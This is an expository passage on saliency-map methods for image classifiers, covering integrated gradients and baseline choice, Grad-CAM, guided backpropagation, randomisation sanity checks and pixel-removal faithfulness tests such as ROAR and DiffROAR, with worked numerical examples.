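In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the score. The attributions always add up to the difference between the scores at the photograph and the baseline, a property called completeness. Gradient times input is the same calculation with a black baseline and only one step, taken at the photograph.

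Programs approximate the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually bring the total within 5% of the correct difference, and they recommend checking this each time. They define the method for an output between 0 and 1, such as a class probability. Part of the saturation the method is meant to fix may therefore come from the softmax, which flattens near certainty, rather than from the layers below it.

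Unlike the raw map, integrated gradients measures how much of the score difference between two images is due to each pixel when all the pixels change together in proportion. Changing the inputs in another way can give a different result. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole change to x₁. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches inputs on one at a time and averages over every order, attributes half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

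They nevertheless argued that their method was the only one of its kind to satisfy certain reasonable conditions. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they provide new sets of conditions that do identify the method uniquely. Such proofs help only if one accepts the conditions, and they do not determine which baseline to use.

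### Choosing a baseline

Black is the usual baseline for photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues chose it because a black image shows no object and gives a score near zero. But the four-pixel example shows that the saliency map depends heavily on the baseline.

| Baseline | Score at baseline | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (all 0) | 0 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
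| Grey (all 0.5) | 0 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| White (all 1) | 2 | −0.2 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | −1.4 |

The attributions in every row satisfy completeness, but x₂'s attribution is positive with a black baseline and negative with a grey or white one. Black and grey both have a score of zero, so the recommended check doesn't distinguish between them.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) examines the problem on real photographs. With a black baseline, the map of a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale, and a baseline of any other single colour likewise leaves out parts of that colour. A blurred copy of the photograph avoids this but gives more weight to pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise does not always miss the same colour, but a single noisy baseline leaves random gaps, so one has to average over many. Expected gradients averages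 over baselines drawn from the training photographs, but it converges more slowly.

The article doesn't conclude that any one baseline is best. Baselines from the training photographs and from uniform noise did well when the authors removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured the drop in the score. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when they removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that such a test can favour the baseline that represents missing pixels in the same way as the test.

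Integrated gradients also leaves speckle in the map, because the straight line from the baseline to the image crosses many regions where the gradient is erratic. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) replaces this line with a path that brings in the least important pixels first, and its maps show less noise outside the object. The new path depends on the network's gradients, so two pixels with identical roles may no longer get equal credit.

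### Moving to the last convolutional layer

Grad-CAM avoids most of the speckle by stopping the backward pass early. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer because its features are close to whole objects and parts but still have positions. The layer outputs a stack of feature maps, and A^k_ij is the value of map k at row i and column j. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score over its Z positions, and then adds up the weighted maps:

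α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij

L_c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

The final ReLU keeps only regions that count in favour of the class. The method needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, so it takes as little computation as a raw saliency map.

Grad-CAM loses resolution. For the VGG-16 network, its map L_c has 14 by 14 cells and is enlarged to cover the 224-by-224 photograph, so each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide. The map can't show whether the network responded to an eye or to the fur beside it. But it depends much more on the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues got a map on the cat for "tiger cat" and on the dog for "boxer", while guided backpropagation gave almost the same picture for both classes.

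The coarser map also locates objects more accurately. On the ImageNet localisation task with VGG-16, its top-5 error was 46.4%, compared with 51.5% for the raw gradient. Both methods used the same predicted labels, so better labelling can't explain the gap, but their procedures for drawing boxes differed.

Grad-CAM is meant to find coarse regions containing features that tend to raise the class score. This is closer to measuring contribution than to measuring pixel sensitivity, as the raw map does, but Draelos and Carin show that Grad-CAM can fail to measure contribution correctly. Suppose one feature map has the value 1 in two cells, and the gradients there are 3 and −1. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM marks both cells equally, although the second lowers the score. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell's value by its own gradient before adding up the maps, which gives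 3 and −1.

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree when a network averages each feature map over all positions and then applies one layer of weights, because the gradient is then the same in every cell. HiResCAM also reproduces the calculation of the score, apart from the constant bias, in any network with a single fully connected layer after its last convolution. VGG-16 has three such layers, so neither method is guaranteed to reproduce the calculation there. Even where the guarantee holds, it applies to cells of the last convolutional layer, not to regions of the photograph. Each cell depends on a patch of the photograph much wider than the square beneath it, so pixels outside a bright square may contribute to its value.

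## Do the cleaner-looking maps depend on what the network has learned?

Guided backpropagation shows whiskers, feathers and outlines in fine lines where a raw saliency map has scattered dots. It does this by changing how the backward pass goes through the ReLU. DeconvNet, an older method, changes the same step in a different way. Neither method produces a derivative of the class score, so the linear approximation behind saliency maps doesn't justify their results. The sharper maps may still show what the network relies on, but they could also be little more than filtered copies of the photograph, in which case they would look much the same whatever the network had learned.

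### Three ways back through a ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus used DeconvNet to show which pattern in a photograph had activated a chosen hidden unit. The method runs the photograph through the network, sets every other activation in that unit's layer to zero, and sends the remaining value back towards the pixels. At each layer, it first undoes the max-pooling by putting each value back at the position that held the maximum in the forward pass. It then sets negative values to zero and applies the layer's filters in flipped form. Zeiler and Fergus removed negative values because a ReLU never outputs them, and they wanted the reconstructions of its output to be non-negative too.

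Simonyan and colleagues compared DeconvNet's steps with ordinary backpropagation, one type of layer at a time. Take a one-dimensional filter with weights (a, b, c), whose output at position i is a·x_{i−1} + b·x_i + c·x_{i+1}. The value x_i contributes to three outputs, with weight c at position i − 1, b at position i and a at position i + 1. Its gradient is therefore c·g_{i−1} + b·g_i + a·g_{i+1}, where g is the gradient arriving from above. This applies the original filter in reverse order, as DeconvNet does. At a max-pooling step, both methods send the value to the position that held the maximum. They differ only at the ReLU, where backpropagation blocks the signal if the forward input was negative, while DeconvNet blocks it if the signal itself is negative.

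In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) trained an ImageNet classifier without max-pooling. DeconvNet therefore had no recorded maxima to use, and it gave no recognisable pictures for the higher layers. They solved this with guided backpropagation, which combines the two blocking rules. They argued that a negative signal comes from a unit that lowers the activation being visualised, so dropping the signal leaves only the units that raise that activation.

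Write y for the ReLU's input in the forward pass and R for the signal arriving from the layer above. The three rules then pass down:

- Gradient: R if y > 0, otherwise 0
- DeconvNet: R if R > 0, otherwise 0
- Guided backpropagation: R if y > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

| Forward input y | Arriving signal R | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
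| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The earlier four-pixel network, with S = 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 3·max(0, x₃ − x₄), illustrates the loss. For the image (0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.5), both ReLUs are on and the score is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The gradient is (2, 2, −3, 3). Guided backpropagation blocks the −3 at the second ReLU and returns (2, 2, 0, 0), so the map omits the evidence that brought the score down to 0. DeconvNet also returns (2, 2, 0, 0), and would for any image, because its ReLU rule does not use the forward pass. In a larger network, a photograph affects the DeconvNet picture only through the recorded positions of the maxima.

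DeconvNet and guided backpropagation were both useful in practice. Zeiler and Fergus used DeconvNet to picture the second layer of the 2012 contest winner and found regular artefacts, which they traced to the first layer's stride of 4. They reduced the stride to 2 and the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7, and the new network classified images more accurately. Springenberg and colleagues found that guided backpropagation produced clearly sharper pictures than DeconvNet, even on a standard network trained with max-pooling.

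In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) applied guided backpropagation to four networks with top-1 errors from 23.4% to 41.8%, using photographs of a wombat and a space shuttle. The networks with lower errors gave sharper pictures, and they presented this as a way to understand why some architectures perform better. But the networks differed in architecture as well as accuracy, and either could have produced the sharper pictures. Untrained copies of the same four networks would have been a good control.

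### Recovering a photograph from random weights

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, tested a trained VGG-16 network on a photograph of a tabby cat. When they switched to the score of another class, the saliency map changed greatly, but the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation pictures hardly changed. They confirmed this on 10,000 ImageNet images by measuring the distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. Again, the saliency map changed substantially while the other two pictures stayed almost the same.

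Their explanation starts from a network that has learned nothing. It has one convolutional layer with N filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that computes the class scores:

S_k = Σ_i Σ_j V_ijk · ReLU(w_i · y_j)

Here y_j is the j-th patch of the image, w_i is the i-th filter, and V_ijk is the weight from that filter's output at that patch to class k. Every weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c.

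For each patch, all three methods return a weighted sum of the filters. They differ in which filters they include and which class weights they keep.

| Method | Filters included | Class weights kept | Result with many filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Those with w_i · y_j > 0 | All | Noise |
| DeconvNet | All | Positive only | Noise |
| Guided backpropagation | Those with w_i · y_j > 0 | Positive only | The patch |

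About half of the random filters give a positive output on any one patch. Each of these points at least slightly in the direction of the patch, while in every other direction they are as likely to point one way as the other. Averaged over many filters, the other directions cancel:

average of w_i · 1[w_i · y_j > 0] ≈ (c/√(2π)) · y_j/‖y_j‖

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. So the average is a scaled copy of the patch.

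Suppose the patch has two pixels, with values (1, 0), and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two respond to the patch, and their sum is (2, 0), twice the patch. Adding up all four filters, as DeconvNet does, gives (0, 0). With the gradient, the class weights of the first two could be 1 and −1, and the weighted sum would then be (0, 2), which does not resemble the patch.

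Guided backpropagation needs both of its blocking rules to recover the image. The forward rule selects filters that resemble the patch, and dropping negative signals keeps those filters from cancelling each other out. The class affects the result only through the positive values of V, which have the same average for every class, so the picture is nearly the same for every class. Overlapping patches then combine into a close copy of the original photograph. The proof assumes that all patches have about the same norm, but in a real photograph the norms vary. Because the formula divides by the norm, faint patches should appear in the result about as strongly as bright ones.

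The averaging works with fewer filters when the filters are small, because the number required grows with the number of weights in each filter. For 3-by-3 filters on a colour image, which have 27 weights, Nie and colleagues estimate that keeping the error below 0.1 takes thousands of filters at most. A fully connected unit on a 224-by-224 image has 150,528 weights, so the same averaging would take far more units than any real layer has.

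Their experiments support this. With 256 random 7-by-7-pixel filters, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the gradient and DeconvNet produced noise. With 4,096 random fully connected units, all three methods produced noise. Even on a smaller 64-by-64-pixel image, 70,000 fully connected units produced a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

DeconvNet behaves much like guided backpropagation when the network has max-pooling. Max-pooling sends the signal back only to the largest value in each block, which is usually positive, so most of the filters that did not respond to the patch drop out of the sum. The two methods still differ because a block may contain no positive value, or several. Nie and colleagues suggest that this difference may cause the odd textures in DeconvNet pictures. In an untrained VGG-16 network, both methods reproduced the photograph in fine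 detail.

### Trained networks

Nie and colleagues' theorem assumes random filters, so it does not cover trained ones. Trained first-layer filters mostly respond to edges, so a patch without edges may activate few of them and be missing from the picture. Higher layers remove more patches. A guided picture from a trained network is therefore a partial copy of the photograph, often without the background, which is why it can look like an explanation.

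To find out which layers remove the background, Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left the rest random. Each additional group of trained convolutional layers removed more of the background from the picture. Training the fully connected layers as well made almost no difference, although these layers compute the class scores. They also randomised single layers of the trained network. A random first layer blurred the picture, and a random middle layer left it sharp but with much of the background still there. Randomising a layer in the last convolutional group had little visible effect.

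So guided backpropagation depends on some of what the network has learned, mainly in the earlier layers. There is also good evidence that it ignores the class, at least for VGG-16, but the theoretical explanation of why it does so after training is weaker. Nie and colleagues compared two units in the first fully connected layer, found that their incoming weights had very similar distributions, and inferred that the modified gradients of all such units are nearly the same. But two units with the same distribution of weights can have their large weights on different features.

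### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned the comparison with an untrained network into a general test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). If a map depends on what the network has learned, replacing the learned weights with random values should change the map. In the cascading version, they randomised a trained network's weights layer by layer from the top down, recomputing the map after each step. Randomising all of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, took 17 steps. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the other layers trained. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

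The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights. Guided backpropagation showed no change that they considered meaningful, however much of the network they randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation picture by a Grad-CAM map pixel by pixel, didn't change either. In one example, the guided backpropagation picture for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays was virtually indistinguishable from the one for a network with random weights.

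The result for Grad-CAM is less clear than this verdict suggests, because it depends on the similarity measure. One measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two pictures patch by patch. By that measure, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as the guided pictures did. Smooth maps with large empty areas may simply resemble one another under SSIM.

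In the integrated gradients map for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers had randomised several groups of layers. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they compared absolute values. But when they kept the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the class, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

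Much of this comes from multiplying by the image, which copies part of the image into the map. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied the same image by two unrelated random vectors, and the image's structure dominated both products. The effect was strongest for MNIST digits, where most pixels are exactly zero.

In a further test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The guided backpropagation map also changed visibly this time, but it still gave positive values to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have accepted it as an explanation. This failure is less severe than the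 one in the weight test, but it is still a problem for anyone who judges a map by whether it covers the object, since this network had learned nothing general about digits.

### Edges without training

An edge detector marks places where brightness changes sharply. It can be as simple as subtracting each pixel from its neighbour, and it needs no classifier or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with several saliency maps and found them strikingly similar, especially those from guided backpropagation. Edges tend to lie on the object, so an edge picture can look like a reasonable explanation of why a network chose the label "junco".

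They showed how such edges can arise with a network that has a single 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU at each position, and a score that adds up all the outputs. A pixel in the interior of the image affects nine of these outputs. Its gradient is the sum of the filter weights for those of the nine ReLUs that are on:

∂S/∂x_ij = Σ_k Σ_l a_{i+k, j+l} · w_kl

where a is 1 for a ReLU that is on and 0 for one that is off, and k and l each run from −1 to 1. In a uniform area, all nine are in the same state, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some are on and others off, and the gradient differs from that of the surroundings. An arbitrary filter is enough for this.

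In the edge example, the top layer gives every ReLU output a weight of 1 in the score, so no negative signals arise and the gradient is identical to guided backpropagation. Random class weights would make the gradient's sign vary from place to place and break up the edges, which is consistent with Nie and colleagues' finding that the gradient of a random network is noise.

The analogy with edge detectors has limits. When Nie and colleagues ran a vertical edge detector on the same photographs, it kept some background patches that guided backpropagation on a trained network removed. The trained filters carry information about which textures the network responds to, but this information is the same for every class, so it can't explain why the network preferred one label to another.

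### Objections to the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two kinds of test. In the first, they divided 1,000 ImageNet images into small regions, replaced the 30 regions with the highest attributions in each image with blurred copies, and tracked how fast the predicted probability fell in three networks. It fell substantially faster when the regions were chosen by guided backpropagation than by the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. In the second, the randomisation test, guided backpropagation did worse than those three methods.

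One reason lies in how the randomisation test measures change. For two maps A and B, SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Say both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. Two maps with a covariance of 0.5 get about 0.50, and two unrelated maps get 0.005. Since a low similarity counts as a good result, a method that returned fresh random noise every time would do almost perfectly. Binder and colleagues proved similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference.

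This matters for the raw gradient because it is noisy in trained networks too. After scaling each map so that its mean square is 1, two unrelated maps with zero mean differ by a mean square of 2. The difference between the gradient maps from before and after randomisation was close to 2. Some of that difference must reflect the new weights, but the test can't separate this from ordinary noise. A smoother method that depended on the weights just as much would score worse.

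Binder and colleagues also questioned how much a faithful map should change. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the score cannot depend on it, whatever the weights above them, so its attribution should stay near zero. They randomised the upper part of VGG-16 and computed maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. Hats, fish outlines and a golf ball remained prominent in the maps, while grass and the surface of a lake remained faint.

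A probability argument extends this to units that do respond. Suppose the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of activations, and both groups feed into a unit with random weights. When the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. Strongly activated regions therefore tend to dominate the result under most random weights. The proof covers only a single unit, but the maps from whole networks looked consistent with it.

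Residual networks retain even more after a layer is randomised, because their skip connections carry activations around it. In a ResNet-34 with one randomised layer near the top, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original scores. The network had changed only a little, so a map that changed completely would misrepresent it.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, but they are weaker as a defense of guided backpropagation. Its maps for Inception v3 stayed the same even when every layer was random, so learned lower layers can't explain the result, and neither can noise in other methods. The blurring result is some evidence for guided backpropagation, but it has another possible explanation. Guided backpropagation marks edges and texture, and blurring removes them, which may lower a classifier's confidence whatever the class.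 Running an edge detector through the same test would help settle this.

Results also vary with the task. As Binder and colleagues report, Yona and Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that some methods had failed because of the task used in the original experiments, not because they ignored the weights. In the same year, Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that a single method can perform very differently when the network and the task change. One possible reason is that if each picture contains one bright object on a black background, many different networks will depend on the same pixels, so their maps should look alike.

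### Passing and failing

Researchers still use guided backpropagation as a benchmark for new methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) cites the 2018 randomisation paper, but none of the measures in its main comparison randomises the network. They test how fast the score falls when highly ranked pixels are changed, how well the map matches the object's outline, and how stable the map is under small changes to the image. On VGG-16, the highest point of the guided map lay on the object in about 88% of the test images, compared with 80% for integrated gradients and 46% for a random map. On ResNet-18, guided backpropagation had the best result of all the listed methods when the top 20% of pixels were removed in order.

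Zimmermann and Loho chose the best layer for guided backpropagation on separate images, so they compared against a fairly strong version of the method. But we would also expect a partial copy of the photograph to match the object's outline and stay stable, so scores like these don't rule out the possibility that the map would look similar for another class.

Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the network's behaviour does. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether it changes the map at all. If randomising all the weights leaves the map unchanged, even when the comparison keeps the signs of its values, the map can't show what training added. Someone debugging the bone-age network couldn't use its guided picture to see which bones the network had learned to rely on, because an untrained network gives the same picture. A failure is harder to interpret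 if the researchers randomised only the upper layers or compared only absolute values.

Passing the test shows only that the weights affect the map in some way. A program that generated a random map, using the weights as the seed, would also pass with an excellent score. For the raw gradient, passing adds little information, because the map is defined as the derivative of the class score and therefore depends on the weights just as the score does.

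## Do the pixels with the largest gradients hold the evidence the network uses?

A saliency map can depend on a network's weights and still mark the wrong pixels. To test whether the marked pixels matter to the network, researchers remove them and measure the effect on the output. If the map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network computes and not just what looks plausible, removing the top-ranked pixels should degrade the output more than removing others. For raw gradients, the result depends on how researchers remove the pixels and how they train the network.

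### Deleting and inserting regions

A deletion test is much like Llorente and colleagues' test, which blacked out pixels in order of rank, but it records the class probability after each step. Again, a smaller area under the curve means a better ranking. An insertion test starts from an uninformative image and adds the parts back in the same order. A good ranking makes the probability rise early, which gives a large area.

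Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, ran both tests on a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. They cut each photograph into about 64 regions and ranked those instead of single pixels. The table gives their results for images the network classified correctly and adds the difference between the two areas.

| Method | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) | Difference |
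|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.466 | 0.375 | 0.091 |
| RISE | 0.622 | 0.248 | 0.374 |
| HSIC | 0.625 | 0.227 | 0.398 |
| Greedy search | 0.841 | 0.130 | 0.711 |
| TRACE, then greedy search | 0.848 | 0.142 | 0.706 |

RISE runs the network on many randomly masked copies of the photograph and ranks regions by the scores of the copies that left them visible. HSIC uses similar masks but measures the statistical dependence between each region's visibility and the score. Greedy search tries every remaining region at each step and keeps the one that helps most. TRACE first looks for a good set of eight regions, then continues from that set with greedy search.

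The difference column provides the table's only comparison with chance, and it is a rough one. If the regions are ranked at random, inserting 30% of them is equivalent to deleting 70%, because both leave a random 30% visible. The insertion and deletion areas should therefore be equal on average, and their difference should average zero, provided that both tests fill the gaps in the same way. By this measure, the gradient is only slightly better than random.

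The search methods lead partly because they choose regions by running the network on masked images, and the test then scores them on the same kind of image. They also need about 4,000 runs of the network per photograph, while the gradient needs one forward and one backward pass. Even so, their results show how much better than the gradient a method can score. Adding TRACE improved the insertion area but worsened the deletion area, so the two tests don't always agree.

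A more basic problem is that a photograph with holes looks unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may fall for that reason rather than because the network lost its evidence. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images masked in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still there.

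### Retraining on masked images

Hooker and colleagues built their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), around this observation. It has four steps:

1. Compute a ranking of the pixels for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

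A better ranking should cause a larger drop in accuracy. The researchers repeated the training five times for each setting, on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs.

They first checked the test on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information. They ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first, and removed them in that order. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, so the ranking would have looked good in a plain deletion test. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 useless inputs.

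On all three photograph datasets, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking at every level. A simple edge filter did as well as these methods or better.

The worse-than-random result probably applies to signed gradients. The formula that Hooker and colleagues give for the gradient ranking has no absolute value, and when they squared the gradients first, the ranking did slightly better than random. Squaring would not have changed the ranking if the values had already been positive. A class saliency map discards the sign, so the squared version is the closer match to it, and a fairer reading of ROAR is that such maps do little better than random, rather than worse.

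Signs seem to matter for SmoothGrad too. Averaging the signed gradients of 15 noisy copies did no better than using a single gradient, and often did worse. Averaging their squares (SmoothGrad-Squared) did far better than random on every dataset, as did taking their variance (VarGrad). Hooker and colleagues did not determine why, but noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels. Removing whole objects would help in this test, because when only scattered pixels are missing, a new network can learn to use their neighbours, which usually have almost the same colour.

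*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) gives some evidence that ROAR favors smooth maps. On CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM slightly outperformed the paper's own method, which produces more detailed maps. The authors suspected that smoothness gave Grad-CAM the advantage, so they smoothed their own maps, and this eliminated the difference. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation again did badly in the same experiment, as retrained networks kept their accuracy until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

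The most obvious objection to ROAR is that it scores one network's map by the accuracy of a different, retrained network. Suppose the original network recognises geese by the water around them, and its map correctly marks the water. A new network trained on geese without water can learn to recognise the neck instead, so accuracy stays high and the correct map gets a poor score. *GANMEX* (2020) accordingly describes ROAR as more a measure of how well a method finds a dataset's key features.

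Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. They argued that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. If it doesn't, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have carried the same information, so a bad ROAR result is harder to interpret than a good one.

Another objection is that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. If a method removes exactly the goose from each photograph, the new network can learn the class from the outline of the hole. The method then fails the test because it found the object. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that this leak of class information strongly affects such tests. It could also help explain how a method can do worse than random, since a random mask has no shape to learn from.

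Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. This makes the mask hard to detect, and the test needs no retraining. Choices like these affect which method ranks highest. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have led to incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

### Top-ranked against bottom-ranked pixels

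ROAR compares a ranking with chance, but it doesn't directly compare the pixels at the top with those at the bottom. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made that comparison. They ranked pixels by the absolute value of the gradient of the predicted class's score, which is close to what a class saliency map shows. They then trained one new network on images that kept only the top k% of the pixels, and another on images that kept only the bottom k%, with the rest set to zero:

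DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

For example, if the two networks reach 60% and 45%, the score is 15 percentage points. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest.

Shah and colleagues tested ordinary and adversarially trained networks on four datasets, averaging five runs for each setting.

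| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Two hidden layers, no convolution | Positive | Positive, and 10–30 points higher at k = 10% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | Two hidden layers, no convolution | Mostly no better than random | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |

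The failure of ordinary networks varies with the dataset and the network design. On SVHN, their gradients did rank the useful pixels higher. Three other convolutional designs scored about −5, 2 and 1 points at k = 20%, which is bad but not much worse than random. Adversarial training raised all three scores to about 15 points. The benefit also grew with the size of the alterations the network had learned to withstand.

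Robust networks have more informative gradients than ordinary ones, but they were also less accurate on unaltered images. Training a robust copy of an ordinary classifier also can't be relied on to explain the original, because the two networks may use different features.

DiffROAR shares some of ROAR's weaknesses. Shah and colleagues got the same results on CIFAR-10 when they replaced the zeros with random noise. But a patch of noise is as visible as a black one, so the shape of the mask could still reveal the class. They also had to assume that retrained networks learn the same features as the original, which they considered the main limitation of both tests.

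### BlockMNIST: a dataset with known evidence

To avoid that assumption, they built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which decides the class. The other contains a square patch with diagonal lines, which is the same for both classes. The digit is on top in half of the images.

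Ordinary and robust networks both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. When the researchers blanked out the patch, the predicted label stayed the same for almost every image, so the networks evidently based their decisions on the digit.

The gradients of the ordinary networks nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while those of the robust networks highlighted only the digit. This held for a ResNet-18 and a network without convolution, as well as for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits at once.

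Shah and colleagues proposed that the gradient at one image is also large in places where other images have their evidence, which they called feature leakage. Under this hypothesis, the patch has large gradients because a digit could have been there. To test this, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always on top. Ordinary networks trained on it had large gradients on the digit and small ones on the patch, as expected if the hypothesis is right.

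Networks trained with the digit on top got only about 55% right when it was at the bottom, barely better than guessing. Position can matter to a ResNet, even though it applies the same filters everywhere, because filters near the border of an image can respond to the border itself, and the network can learn from this where things are.

The researchers also considered whether the bad gradients were left over from the random weights at the start of training. They found no correlation between the gradients before and after training, and those after training were at least ten times larger. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and a method that covers small patches of the image all marked the empty block, as the raw gradients did.

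As with the rooster behind the yellow flowers, the gradient is right in one sense, since drawing part of a digit over the patch could well change the score. But someone using a saliency map to see why the network chose "1" would wrongly conclude that the patch was part of the reason.

### Why ordinary training allows leakage

Shah and colleagues also studied a version of the problem with only ten inputs. In each example, one of the first five inputs is either 1 or −1, and the other nine are 0. The class is the sign of the nonzero input. Two quite different scores solve this task:

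A = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

B = 2 × Σᵢ [max(0, xᵢ − 0.5) − max(0, −xᵢ − 0.5)], with i from 1 to 5

A and B give the same score on every unaltered example, but only A leaks. When x₃ = 1, for instance, both scores are 1. The gradient of A is 1 for each of the first five inputs, whichever of them holds the evidence. The gradient of B is 2 for x₃ and 0 for the rest, because an input of 0 lies in the flat stretch between −0.5 and 0.5.

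Their theorem shows that leakage of A's kind can arise in a trained network. It covers a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, in the limit of infinitely many hidden units. Each example consists of d blocks of inputs. One block, chosen at random from the first half, contains the signal, and every block contains a little noise, scaled by a factor smaller than 1/(10d). Earlier work had shown that if gradient descent converges in this setting, it reaches a max-margin classifier, one that separates the classes as widely as possible for the size of its weights. Shah and colleagues proved that there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient

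- has the same nonzero size in every block of the first half, whichever one holds the signal, and
- is zero in every block of the second half.

The theorem uses the gradient of the training loss, but with two classes this is a multiple of the gradient of the score, so both gradients have the same pattern. The network has learned which places can hold evidence, but its gradient doesn't show which of them holds it in a given image.

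The theorem guarantees only that such a classifier exists, so a given training run could still produce a different one. But a network with 10,000 hidden units, trained on the ten-input task, put equal weight on all five inputs. We should expect this if training favours small weights, since A needs much smaller weights than B to reach the same score.

The same example suggests why adversarial training helps. If an attacker can change every input by up to 0.35, then starting from x₃ = 1, lowering the first five inputs reduces A to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, which gives the wrong class. B falls only to 2 × (0.65 − 0.5) = 0.3, because the four inputs that are now −0.35 are still in the flat stretch. Adversarial training therefore penalises A but not B. When Shah and colleagues trained the same network to withstand changes of 0.35, its gradient did single out the input with the evidence.

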